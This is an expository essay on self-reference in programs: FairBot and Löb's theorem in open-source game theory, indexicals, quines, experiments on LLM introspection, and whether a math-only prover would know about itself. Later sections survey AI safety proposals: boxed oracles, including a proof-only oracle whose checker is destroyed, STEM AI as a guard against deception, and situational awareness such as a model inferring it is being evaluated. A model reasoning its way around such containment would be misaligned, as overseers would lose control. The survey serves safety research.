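FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Its code seems to allow two outcomes: both copies cooperate because PA proves that they do, or both defect because PA has no such proof. Henkin's question about the sentence that asserts its own provability had the same two apparent answers, and Löb's theorem settles both questions in the same way. Let H be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves □H → H from the code, so by Löb's theorem it proves H, and both copies cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft.

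The mistake is to assume that PA has no proof. The program already determines whether a proof exists, and the proof of Löb's theorem shows how to construct one.

The programs don't have to be identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first", where the two may be in different programming languages. PA proves □B → A and □A → B. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each part, so A and B are both true. PA can follow this reasoning, which gives

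□(A and B) → (A and B)

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two FairBots can even use incompatible proof systems. One can search for proofs in PA⁺, which adds the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA, and the other in PA with the axiom "PA is *inconsistent*". The argument still works because both systems include PA.

### The first few worlds

We can use the tree models of the logic GL to work out such matches without looking for proofs. A single chain of points, or "worlds", is enough for these games. We number each world by how many worlds lie above it, so world 0 is at the top. A sentence □A is true in world n if A is true in every world with a smaller number. FairBot therefore cooperates in world n if its opponent cooperates with it in worlds 0 to n − 1.

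In world 0, □⊥ is true, so this world represents the case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. If PA is sound, neither case is real, and the programs actually do what they do in every world past some number.

When FairBot plays against itself, it cooperates in world 0 because there are no earlier worlds to check. It cooperates in each later world because it cooperated in all the earlier ones. Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot still cooperates in world 0, but it defects in every later world because DefectBot defected in world 0.

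The table shows what the first program in each match does. CooperateBot always cooperates, and PrudentBot is a more selective version of FairBot.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
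| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

How strong a system we need to prove a result also depends on where its row settles. If the answer is the same in every world, PA proves it. PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because world 0 is an exception, but PA⁺ can. To prove that FairBot defects, we have to show that PA has *no* proof of a certain sentence, and PA can't show this about any sentence unless PA is inconsistent. The need to assume consistency is easy to overlook. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, which uses a variant of FairBot, describes it as surprising for such an obvious result.

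FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, since many things that we could describe as unconditional cooperators, such as a cold virus, have no claim on our consideration. Their PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X only if two conditions hold:

1. PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA⁺ proves that X defects against DefectBot.

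CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot both meet the second condition, because PA⁺ proves that each of them defects against DefectBot. For these two, only the first condition remains to be checked, and the argument for two FairBots applies again.

If the second condition used PA instead of PA⁺, PrudentBot would defect against itself, because PA can't prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The test against a third program is also necessary. Suppose a program of this kind checks only what its opponent does against it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with the program, so the program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and cooperates with both.

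### Proofs of limited length

Real programs can't use an oracle, so *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search for proofs only up to a limit. DupocBot(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", is a version of FairBot that searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

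It's no longer obvious that Löb's theorem helps. The program needs a proof about a search through proofs of up to k characters, and that proof must itself fit into k characters. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what DupocBot would do against itself. Around 95 per cent wrongly guessed, as Critch himself had, that the search would end without finding a proof and DupocBot would defect.

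Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that the proof does fit, if k is large enough. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let P(k) be a statement about the number k. In the form needed here, the theorem says that if the system proves

for every k, □ₖP(k) → P(k)

then there is some threshold above which it proves P(k) for every k.

The theorem needs some assumptions about the length of proofs. The system must be able to write the number k in about log k symbols. Binary notation does this, since a trillion takes only 40 digits. In PA's numerals, a trillion takes a trillion symbols, so a proof that mentioned its own length limit would use up the whole limit writing it down. Critch also lets proofs introduce abbreviations, so a long expression has to be written out only once. Finally, if a sentence has a proof of n characters, the system must be able to prove,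 in not too many more characters, that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues assume that the length of this second proof is at most proportional to n.

The argument follows Löb's proof while counting characters. It uses a length g(k) that is well above log k but far below k. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S(k) equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then P(k)".

1. Anyone with a proof of S(k) that short can extend it to a proof of P(k), and the result still has fewer than k characters if k is large.
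2. By the assumption of the theorem, P(k) is then true. This establishes S(k) for all large k at once, in a single proof of fixed length.
3. To get a proof of S(k) for one particular k, we only have to write that number into the general result. This adds about log k characters, so the proof has fewer than g(k).
4. S(k) therefore has a short enough proof, and P(k) follows.

If P(k) is the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", the theorem's assumption follows from the program's code. So for all large enough k, DupocBot(k) finds a proof of P(k) and cooperates with itself. The regress that the students expected doesn't occur, because the proof doesn't retrace the opponent's search step by step. Critch's 2016 paper extends the result to programs that differ from each other, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and allows for longer proofs when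 the other program is longer.

No one knows how large k must be. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for two copies as an open problem, and suggests starting with a weak proof system and counting. Trying every text of up to k characters takes time exponential in k. But as Critch and colleagues point out, the theorem holds for any search order, so both programs can stop immediately if the right proof comes first in the list.

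### When the program looks for the opposite proof

CupodBot(k), short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", looks for a proof that its opponent *defects*. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But the same theorem, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that CupodBot(k) defects against itself when k is large. So whether two copies cooperate depends on which outcome they try to prove. When k is small, CupodBot cooperates with almost anything. If the limit is ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short.

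Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They couldn't prove this, even though exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other. The exchange doesn't obviously turn a short proof about one program into an equally short proof about the other.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem by changing the proof system. It adds two constants to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Programs are named in this system so that the same exchange turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

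Suppose that CupodBot(k) finds a proof that DupocBot(k) defects against it. Exchanging the constants gives an equally long proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k). DupocBot(k) finds this proof and cooperates, so the first proof's conclusion is false, which is impossible in a sound system. The same exchange shows that if DupocBot's search succeeded, CupodBot's would too. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, as each does by default. This holds for every k, which settles the conjecture for this proof system, though not for systems without the symmetry.

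Duclaux and colleagues also formalized their results in about 159,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. AI agents wrote most of the code, and Lean checked every proof. About 96,000 of the lines deal with how long a proof must be to show that another proof exists. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this length is at most proportional to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough because the argument only uses it for proofs that are very short compared with k.

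Some matches are still unresolved. To cooperate with a copy, a bounded PrudentBot has to prove that the copy's search for a proof would fail against DefectBot. The original PrudentBot could use the stronger system PA⁺ for this, but the bounded version has only one system and a limit on proof length. The outcome therefore depends on how many characters the system needs to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction in n characters or fewer. It can always prove this by checking every possible proof of that length, but nobody knows whether a proof of about n characters exists. PrudentBot cooperates with its copy if the proof it needs fits within its limit, and otherwise it defects.

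### Whose behaviour does the program predict?

When FairBot plays against a copy, it predicts what its own text will do and acts on the prediction, so it has a self-model by the definition used here. But FairBot never detects that the opponent's text is its own, because it doesn't compare the two texts. The proof that two differently written FairBots cooperate works equally well for two copies. CliqueBot does compare the texts, but it doesn't need to predict what its opponent will do.

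FairBot uses its own source code to check whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot itself. Barasz and colleagues show what this adds with a program called JustBot, which contains FairBot's code instead of its own. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot has the same condition, so the two programs respond in the same way to every opponent, including copies of themselves. But suppose that an opponent cooperates with the exact text of FairBot and defects against everything else. FairBot and this opponent cooperate with each other. JustBot also cooperates, because it correctly predicts that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, but the opponent defects against JustBot, which gets 0.

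A program can also reason explicitly about its own choice. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, this program defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate. In ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that the program defects is therefore easy to extend to a proof of the statement it looks for, which makes it defect. So it is provable that if there is a proof that the program defects, then it defects, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Against CooperateBot, the statement the program proves is true only because the program doesn't cooperate, so the proof gives no information about what CooperateBot would have done if it had.

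Critch considers a similar question about two copies of the bounded FairBot, which run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Once one copy has proved that the other will cooperate, it could apparently gain 1 by printing D, since its output cannot affect the other room. But a program that printed D at that point would have a different text, and its opponent could not have proved that this program cooperates. The proof is about the text, so it applies to both computers, and neither copy needs information about which room it is in.

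## Does having a description of oneself amount to self-awareness?

Two copies of FairBot can cooperate without information about which room each is in. A person who lacks this kind of information can get stuck. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter, until Perry realized that he was the shopper.

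Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. But he stopped and rearranged his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No description can replace "I" in this explanation. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would have made him look in his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in this store" has the same problem. It also might not fit him, if he had shaved and forgotten, while "I am making a mess" would still be true.

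Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could mark exactly the same sentences in it as true and still disagree about where they are.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes the idea further by imagining two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something without learning a new proposition, because he already knew all the true ones.

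For Lewis, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and believing it means taking one's own world to be in that set. Both gods live in the same world, so no proposition can distinguish them. Lewis therefore treats believing as ascribing a property to oneself. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. A god who believes "I live on the tallest mountain" also ascribes a property to himself, but only one of the two gods has it.

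Lewis borrows another example from Perry, in which an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, but he can't learn from reading alone that he is Lingens. He can work it out if he also looks around and the books describe exactly one person who sees what he is seeing, namely Lingens. Looking around helps because the information it gives him is already about his own position.

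A program that has computed its own source code has something like Lingens's biography, and so does Alexander's machine, which knows exactly which program lists its knowledge. A second copy of the machine would know the same thing, and neither copy could tell from the code which one it was.

### A quine that describes another program

A program can also have a self-description that is no longer true of it. This Python program is the two-line quine with an extra task:

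```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)\nprint(2 * int(input()))'
print(s % s)
print(2 * int(input()))
```

It prints its own three lines, then reads a number and prints its double. Now change one character in the last line and leave the string alone:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)\nprint(2 * int(input()))'
print(s % s)
print(3 * int(input()))
```

Given 5, the new program prints 15, but it still prints the source code of the doubling program. Like the program that miscounted its own characters, it never compares the string with the rest of its code, so it does not detect the error.

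One repair is to read the code that is actually running. Python stores the name of the current program's file under `__file__`, so this line prints the program's text:

```
print(open(__file__).read())
```

Any edit to the file now shows up in the output. The name `__file__` works rather like "I", since it is the same in every program but Python gives it a different value in each. This isn't strictly a quine, because the program gets its text from outside. The program can also still be wrong about the code being run, because if someone edits the file during a run, it may read the new text while the computer is executing the old one.

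Another repair is to compare what the description predicts with what happens:

```
t = 'y = 2 * x'
x = int(input())
y = 3 * x
outcome = y
exec(t)
print(y == outcome)
```

Here t is a wrong description of the third line, and `exec(t)` runs that description as an instruction. For the input 5, the description gives 10 and the real instruction gave 15, so the program prints `False`. For the input 0, both give 0 and the program prints `True`. The comparison tests only the inputs it gets, and by Rice's theorem no general method can decide whether two programs compute the same function. A result of `False` could also mean either that the description is out of date or that the instruction is damaged.

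Even so, this program's output depends on what has happened in the computer running it, much as Lingens's view of the shelves depends on where he is standing. That was not true of the programs that printed "That's me!" Suppose two computers start with the same correct program, and a fault then changes the 2 to a 3 in the third line on one of them. Given the input 5, only the faulty computer prints `False`.

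### Is the right use enough?

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. On their view, self-awareness is just having a self-description with the right connections to perception and action, and the examples of the shopper and the gods don't show that it requires anything more.

Perry's and Lewis's accounts are both compatible with this reply. Perry distinguishes what a person believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Two shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" believe different things, since each belief is about a different person, but they are in the same kind of state, which explains why each checks their own cart. Lewis likewise describes beliefs and desires as parts of a causal network that responds to stimuli and produces behaviour.

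So a functionalist can say that Perry already had the information about the mess, and that the change was that this information began to control what he did with his own cart. The gods are harder to explain this way. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so can't tell where they are looking from. But if one of them decides to throw something and sees manna fall from the tallest mountain, he has good evidence about which god he is. If they can't find out by acting either, the functionalist can attribute their ignorance to a missing connection between their knowledge and their actions.

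The same reply answers Perlis's objection about the robot Ralph, which could order a spare arm for Sue just as it could for itself. Ralph needs an address to order a part for anyone, including itself, but it doesn't need one to move its own arm, because that command goes directly to the motors.

Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) is the best-known attempt to explain the self through self-reference. In Hofstadter's account, a brain contains symbols, which are patterns of activity that stand for things in the world, and one symbol stands for the person whose brain it is. This symbol affects what the person notices and does, and the results change the symbol. Hofstadter calls this kind of cycle a strange loop, and identifies the "I" with the loop rather than with an observer of it.

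Hofstadter's model for self-awareness is Gödel's sentence. But the sentence needs a logician to supply the code, and it does nothing with what it expresses. In Hofstadter's account, a brain's symbols get their meaning from the way they track things, so they don't need an outside reader. His argument therefore depends mostly on the causal loop, which the altered quine lacks even though it refers to a program by Gödel's method.

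Some philosophers deny that indexicals pose a special problem. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2013 verdict that the topic is "an illusion", and defends Perry against it. Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, argues that there are no indexical thoughts if thinking is computation on internal representations. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are, in the sense he meant in 1979. The altered quine is defective whoever is right, because its description would be the same whatever its last line did.

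### A threshold for self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues propose a test of introspection that is functionalist in spirit. It has four criteria:

1. Self-modelling: the system can build a model of its own computation.
2. Self-simulation: it can run the model on hypothetical inputs to predict its own behaviour.
3. Self-evaluation: it can compare the predictions with what actually happens.
4. Self-modification: it can change itself to reduce the differences.

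The six-line program above runs a description and checks the result, but only for one instruction. The programmer also had to supply the description. Cutland's program simulates itself but never compares the simulation with anything.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if its initial architecture includes a working body, a stored description from which it can reconstruct its whole text, and an interpreter that reads the description. They call this the introspection threshold. Crossing it wouldn't guarantee improvement, which also depends on how the system judges and chooses its changes.

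They support the conjecture with two theorems. One states that a program with this architecture can turn into any other program through a finite series of rewrites. Each rewrite of the body also regenerates the description to match, which didn't happen with the altered quine. But the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, and its last step is a rule that outputs the desired text regardless of the input, so the theorem doesn't establish whether such a program would get better.

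The other theorem states that the architecture is necessary, assuming that the system gets no part of its source code from outside and can compute and carry out any edit to any part of itself. To prove this, Zhang and colleagues consider an edit that changes nothing. The result must be the system's complete text, so the system must be able to produce that text.

This step works only if every rewrite outputs the whole program, as it does in their formal model. A program that edits itself in place can overwrite one cell of memory without being able to describe the others. Ordinary computers can also let a program read its own instructions, but the assumption of self-containment excludes this because it counts as help from the environment. The theorem therefore applies to isolated programs that produce complete successors, and few real AI systems are like that. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept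 improving, but it had outside help, so Zhang and colleagues don't count its improvement as autonomous.

They judge current language models to have only "quasi-introspection". The models' self-modelling is partial, their self-simulation weak, their self-evaluation unreliable and their self-modification shallow. Zhang and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- A model can't read its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. There are far too many of them to fit into the text it can process at once.
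- One pass through the network has a limited number of steps. A model can go on for longer by writing out its reasoning, but it is then working on that text and not on a simulation of its weights.
- What a model reports about itself may only repeat what its training texts say about AI.

They also argue that a model could describe its weights only approximately, because weights are numbers and not symbols. This is wrong for any model on a digital computer, since its weights are a finite string of bits. A program can copy that string exactly, and Kleene's theorem applies to it as it does to any other text. The obstacle for the model is getting access to its weights.

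### Can language models report their own states?

Experiments have to determine whether a model's self-reports depend on anything inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes changed. The state must influence the report internally, not through the model reading its earlier output and drawing conclusions. The model must also represent that it is in the state, not only put the state into words. The original quine's description is accurate but not grounded, as changing the last line showed.

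Lindsey tested for grounding by altering the running system, as we did with the quine. A language model processes text through many layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations of several Claude models when they were asked to "tell me about" each of 50 words. For each word, Lindsey subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented the word's concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

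To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 did so in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the public models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, and the injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked on how calm the ocean was.

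*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates the source of this ability in open-weight models. At one injection strength, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8 per cent of injections with no false alarms. When the researchers removed a pattern of activation linked to refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. Before its training as an assistant, the model answered that it detected an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, a real ability to detect injections first appeared during training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones. In Gemma, some components respond to the injection and switch off others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate components.

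Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting injections specifically. In Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" is true exactly when "something is unusual" is true. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these as injections. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect a disturbance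 without reliably identifying its content.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They gave models the same text each time, with ten labelled positions, injected a concept at one position or none, and asked which it was. On average, three models found the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials with an injection, where guessing among the positions would give 10 per cent. Injecting random patterns of the same size gave results below chance. The scores are inflated because the researchers had first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. False alarms were also common in some versions. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

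A model that can locate a disturbance has more than a vague signal that something is odd. Zou and colleagues count this ability as introspection, while Singh and colleagues would want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) takes a position in between. It injected a concept during one turn of a conversation and removed it before the next, and the model's later answers still carried information about which concept had been injected. The paper claims only that the model reads a leftover trace, not that it has a dedicated capacity to monitor itself.

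Models can also fail to report states that clearly affect them. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, and the researchers could detect it in the activations where the answer was forming. But the model reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The researchers could train the model to name the state without error. However, a model trained this way may learn to produce the right report without using the state, which *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls causal bypass. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes to check whether a model uses the same internal structure to make a decision and to report it.

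These abilities come from training, which gave the models components that respond to some of the models' own activations. They don't use the diagonal lemma, the recursion theorem or Löb's theorem, and the models don't compute their own weights or prove anything about themselves. The models are therefore closer to the program that prints `False` than to a quine, and their reports can be grounded without containing any description of how the model works.

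### Can they predict their own behaviour?

A self-model should also help a system predict what it will do. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it outperformed a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This suggested that the first model had information about itself that an observer lacked. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the comparison for a different kind of prediction, with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and finds no such advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, finds that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

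The broadest test gives a mostly negative answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then compared several ways of predicting the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track it at all:

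| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

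The models seem to draw on a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering, and the predicted rate of harmful behaviour fell by 15 percentage points when the model had only a description to go on. This doesn't contradict the injection experiments, because the model's rate of giving in to users across hundreds of conversations isn't present in its activations while it answers, as an injected concept is.

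Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed their behaviour, so each model partly described how it used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and Rogers's version of the recursion theorem solves it in principle. Let f(p) be the model we get by running program p on a list of questions for up to T steps each, recording its answers, and training a fixed starting model on the record. By the theorem, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), so the record of e's answers is true of the trained model. But the e constructed in the proof must compute f(e) before it can answer anything, which includes running its own code on the questions, so it never answers within T steps and the record is blank.

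## Would a system trained only on mathematics come to know about itself?

A language model's reports about itself may just repeat what it has read about AI. A system trained only on mathematics would have no such text to repeat, so anything it came to know about itself would have to come from the theorems or from how people trained and used it.

Researchers have discussed such systems mainly as a way to make AI safe. They hope an AI that knows nothing about people, or nothing about itself, will be unable to deceive or manipulate anyone.

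### Safety through ignorance

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a proposal to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. Developers would also inspect the model's internal workings to make sure it considers nothing outside this "sandbox". A model that has never had to predict human behaviour should be much worse at tricking people, but it could still do valuable work, such as predicting how proteins fold.

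Hubinger points out that the sandbox isn't enough, because a model that considers only what is inside the sandbox could still create other models that consider what is outside. STEM AI also couldn't help with research on aligning other AI systems, since its safety depends on not thinking about people. It might also learn about itself, because engineering includes designing computer chips, and a model that solves such problems has to learn what a computer is.

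An online dialogue between two invented characters, Alice and Bob, leads to a stricter design. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, inside three layers of simulation, and withholds all information about its hardware and about people. Bob replies that it might deduce a great deal from its own code. In the final design, the AI may output only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for sets. A checker reads the proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work, but complains that the AI is now useless for protecting the world from other AIs.

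By this point, the design no longer depends on the AI's ignorance. Even if the AI had deduced everything about its makers, it could only influence whether they see a 0 or a 1.

Steven Byrnes's 2019 post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* relies on a different kind of ignorance. Byrnes's system learns by predicting missing pieces of data from the internet, so it may know a lot about people, computers and AI, but nothing in its model of the world is marked as "me". If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project is using that computer, but it won't conclude that it is the project. It might read its own source code as it would any other text. Byrnes argues that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective, which is also the problem Lewis's two gods face.

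The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that nobody knows how to build such a system. Byrnes had given the supposedly easy example of a program that takes an input, does a deterministic computation and outputs the result, which is the same wherever the program runs. Shah pointed out that a deterministic program can also be an AI agent that represents its own actions. Knowing that you affect the world also often helps you to predict it, so training a system to predict well may give it self-knowledge whether or not anyone wants that. Byrnes withdrew the example and later decided that a safe oracle didn't need to be self-unaware.

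Shah's reason for expecting self-knowledge is much weaker in mathematics. A forecast of share prices can move the prices, but a proof doesn't change whether the theorem is true. A system that only has to find proofs therefore gains little from representing its own existence.

### Four things to tell apart

"Knowing about itself" can mean at least four things here:

1. The system knows theorems about self-reference.
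2. It has its own code, or facts about its training.
3. It has evidence that the code or the facts are its own.
4. It acts on this evidence.

A system trained only on mathematics could learn the relevant theorems from its training data. Mathlib, the main library of computer-checked proofs in the language Lean, includes Kleene's recursion theorem, Rogers's version of it and Rice's theorem. Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and Lawrence Paulson used the proof assistant Isabelle to check proofs of both incompleteness theorems in 2013. The Lean project Foundation has proofs of both, and of Löb's theorem. A system good enough at mathematics could also find these proofs by itself. But a system can prove that some programs compute their own source code without being one of those programs.

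Mathematics also contains the code of every program, since each code is a number, but nothing in it identifies one of them as the system's own. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a theorem prover whose network has 3 billion parameters. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the network has 2^48,000,000,000 possible settings, and AlphaProof would need 48 billion bits of information that aren't in the axioms to identify its own. In a quine, the programmer supplies the corresponding information by writing the stored text into the program.

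The system might be able to know about itself without having its full code. People do, and a single fact such as "I am a program" would be a start. But logic alone can't provide even this. Let c be a name that doesn't occur in the axioms. If the axioms prove that c has some property, they also prove that everything has it, because we can replace c with a variable throughout the proof. Let c be "I". The system can deduce "I am identical to myself" or "if I am a program, I can't solve the halting problem", because these hold for everything. It can't deduce "I am a program" unless its axioms imply that everything is a program.

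If a system did learn that it is a program, though, it could apply any theorem about all programs to itself. A good reasoner could therefore learn a lot about itself from a small amount of leaked information.

### Does better logic bring self-knowledge?

*The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that making AI better at logic also makes it more aware of its own situation. Rules of inference work for any subject. Modus ponens, for example, is as valid for "I am being evaluated" as for "It is raining". The paper infers that general training in reasoning also improves a model's reasoning about itself. It divides situational awareness into five levels, from a model recognizing that it is an AI to predicting its own behaviour. Theorem 1 states that a model's level never falls when its reasoning about external subjects improves, and rises if the improvement is large enough.

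But the theorem assumes that the model has some premises about itself. Current chatbots do, since they can say that they are AI systems and name their developers. The question here is whether a math-only system would have any. If it has none, better deduction only gives it more conclusions that are true of everything.

Sahoo and colleagues consider removing such premises from the training data, but they argue that a model would still get some from its interactions, for example from the structure of a conversation or the pattern of its own answers. That is plausible for a chatbot. But a prover like AlphaProof receives a list of mathematical assumptions and goals, and it isn't obvious that this list contains any premise about the prover.

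Their examples also need more than logic. In one, a model starts from the premise that systems trained on human feedback give answers that people prefer, notices that it gives such answers, and concludes that it was probably trained on human feedback. This is a guess at the best explanation for its answers. Sahoo and colleagues label it modus ponens, but modus ponens would go in the other direction, from the training to the answers. A good guess requires knowing which other kinds of training there are and what they produce, and no theorem of pure mathematics contains that information.

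The argument is also weak in moving from what is valid to what a model can do, because a model may apply a rule that is valid for every subject much better to some subjects than to others. The evidence from language models doesn't settle this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between models' scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what they know about themselves and their circumstances, and on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. This fits the view that awareness grows with ability, but the dataset may simply measure general ability.

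A system can also improve at one kind of self-knowledge without improving at another, so a single ladder with five levels doesn't describe self-knowledge well. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) trained a model on its own internal workings in several ways. After one kind of training, the model detected 20.6 per cent of concepts injected into its activations, compared with none before, while its score on the Situational Awareness Dataset fell from 42.4 to 40.8.

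### What do provers learn from?

Well-known provers of 2025 and 2026 weren't trained only on mathematics. AlphaProof's developers first trained its network on code and mathematical text, then on steps from human proofs in Mathlib. After that, it practised on formal statements that a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a much smaller system built in a similar way.

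*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Minimo, the nearest thing to a math-only system. Minimo starts with only the axioms of one area of mathematics and learns to make up challenging but provable conjectures and prove them.

| System | Text before training on proofs | Steps from human proofs | Statements for practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens (word fragments) | 300,000 | 80 million |
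| NanoProof | 10 billion tokens | 258,000 | 97,000 |
| Minimo | none | none | its own conjectures |

Many stronger provers start from general language models. BFS-Prover, for example, is based on Qwen2.5, and Kripner and Straka point out that Qwen2.5's training texts are undisclosed. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also builds on a large language model, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes training a version by having it work with Lean and other tools. The texts used to train models like these probably include writing about AI, and perhaps about theorem provers, so anything the models know about themselves needn't come from mathematics.

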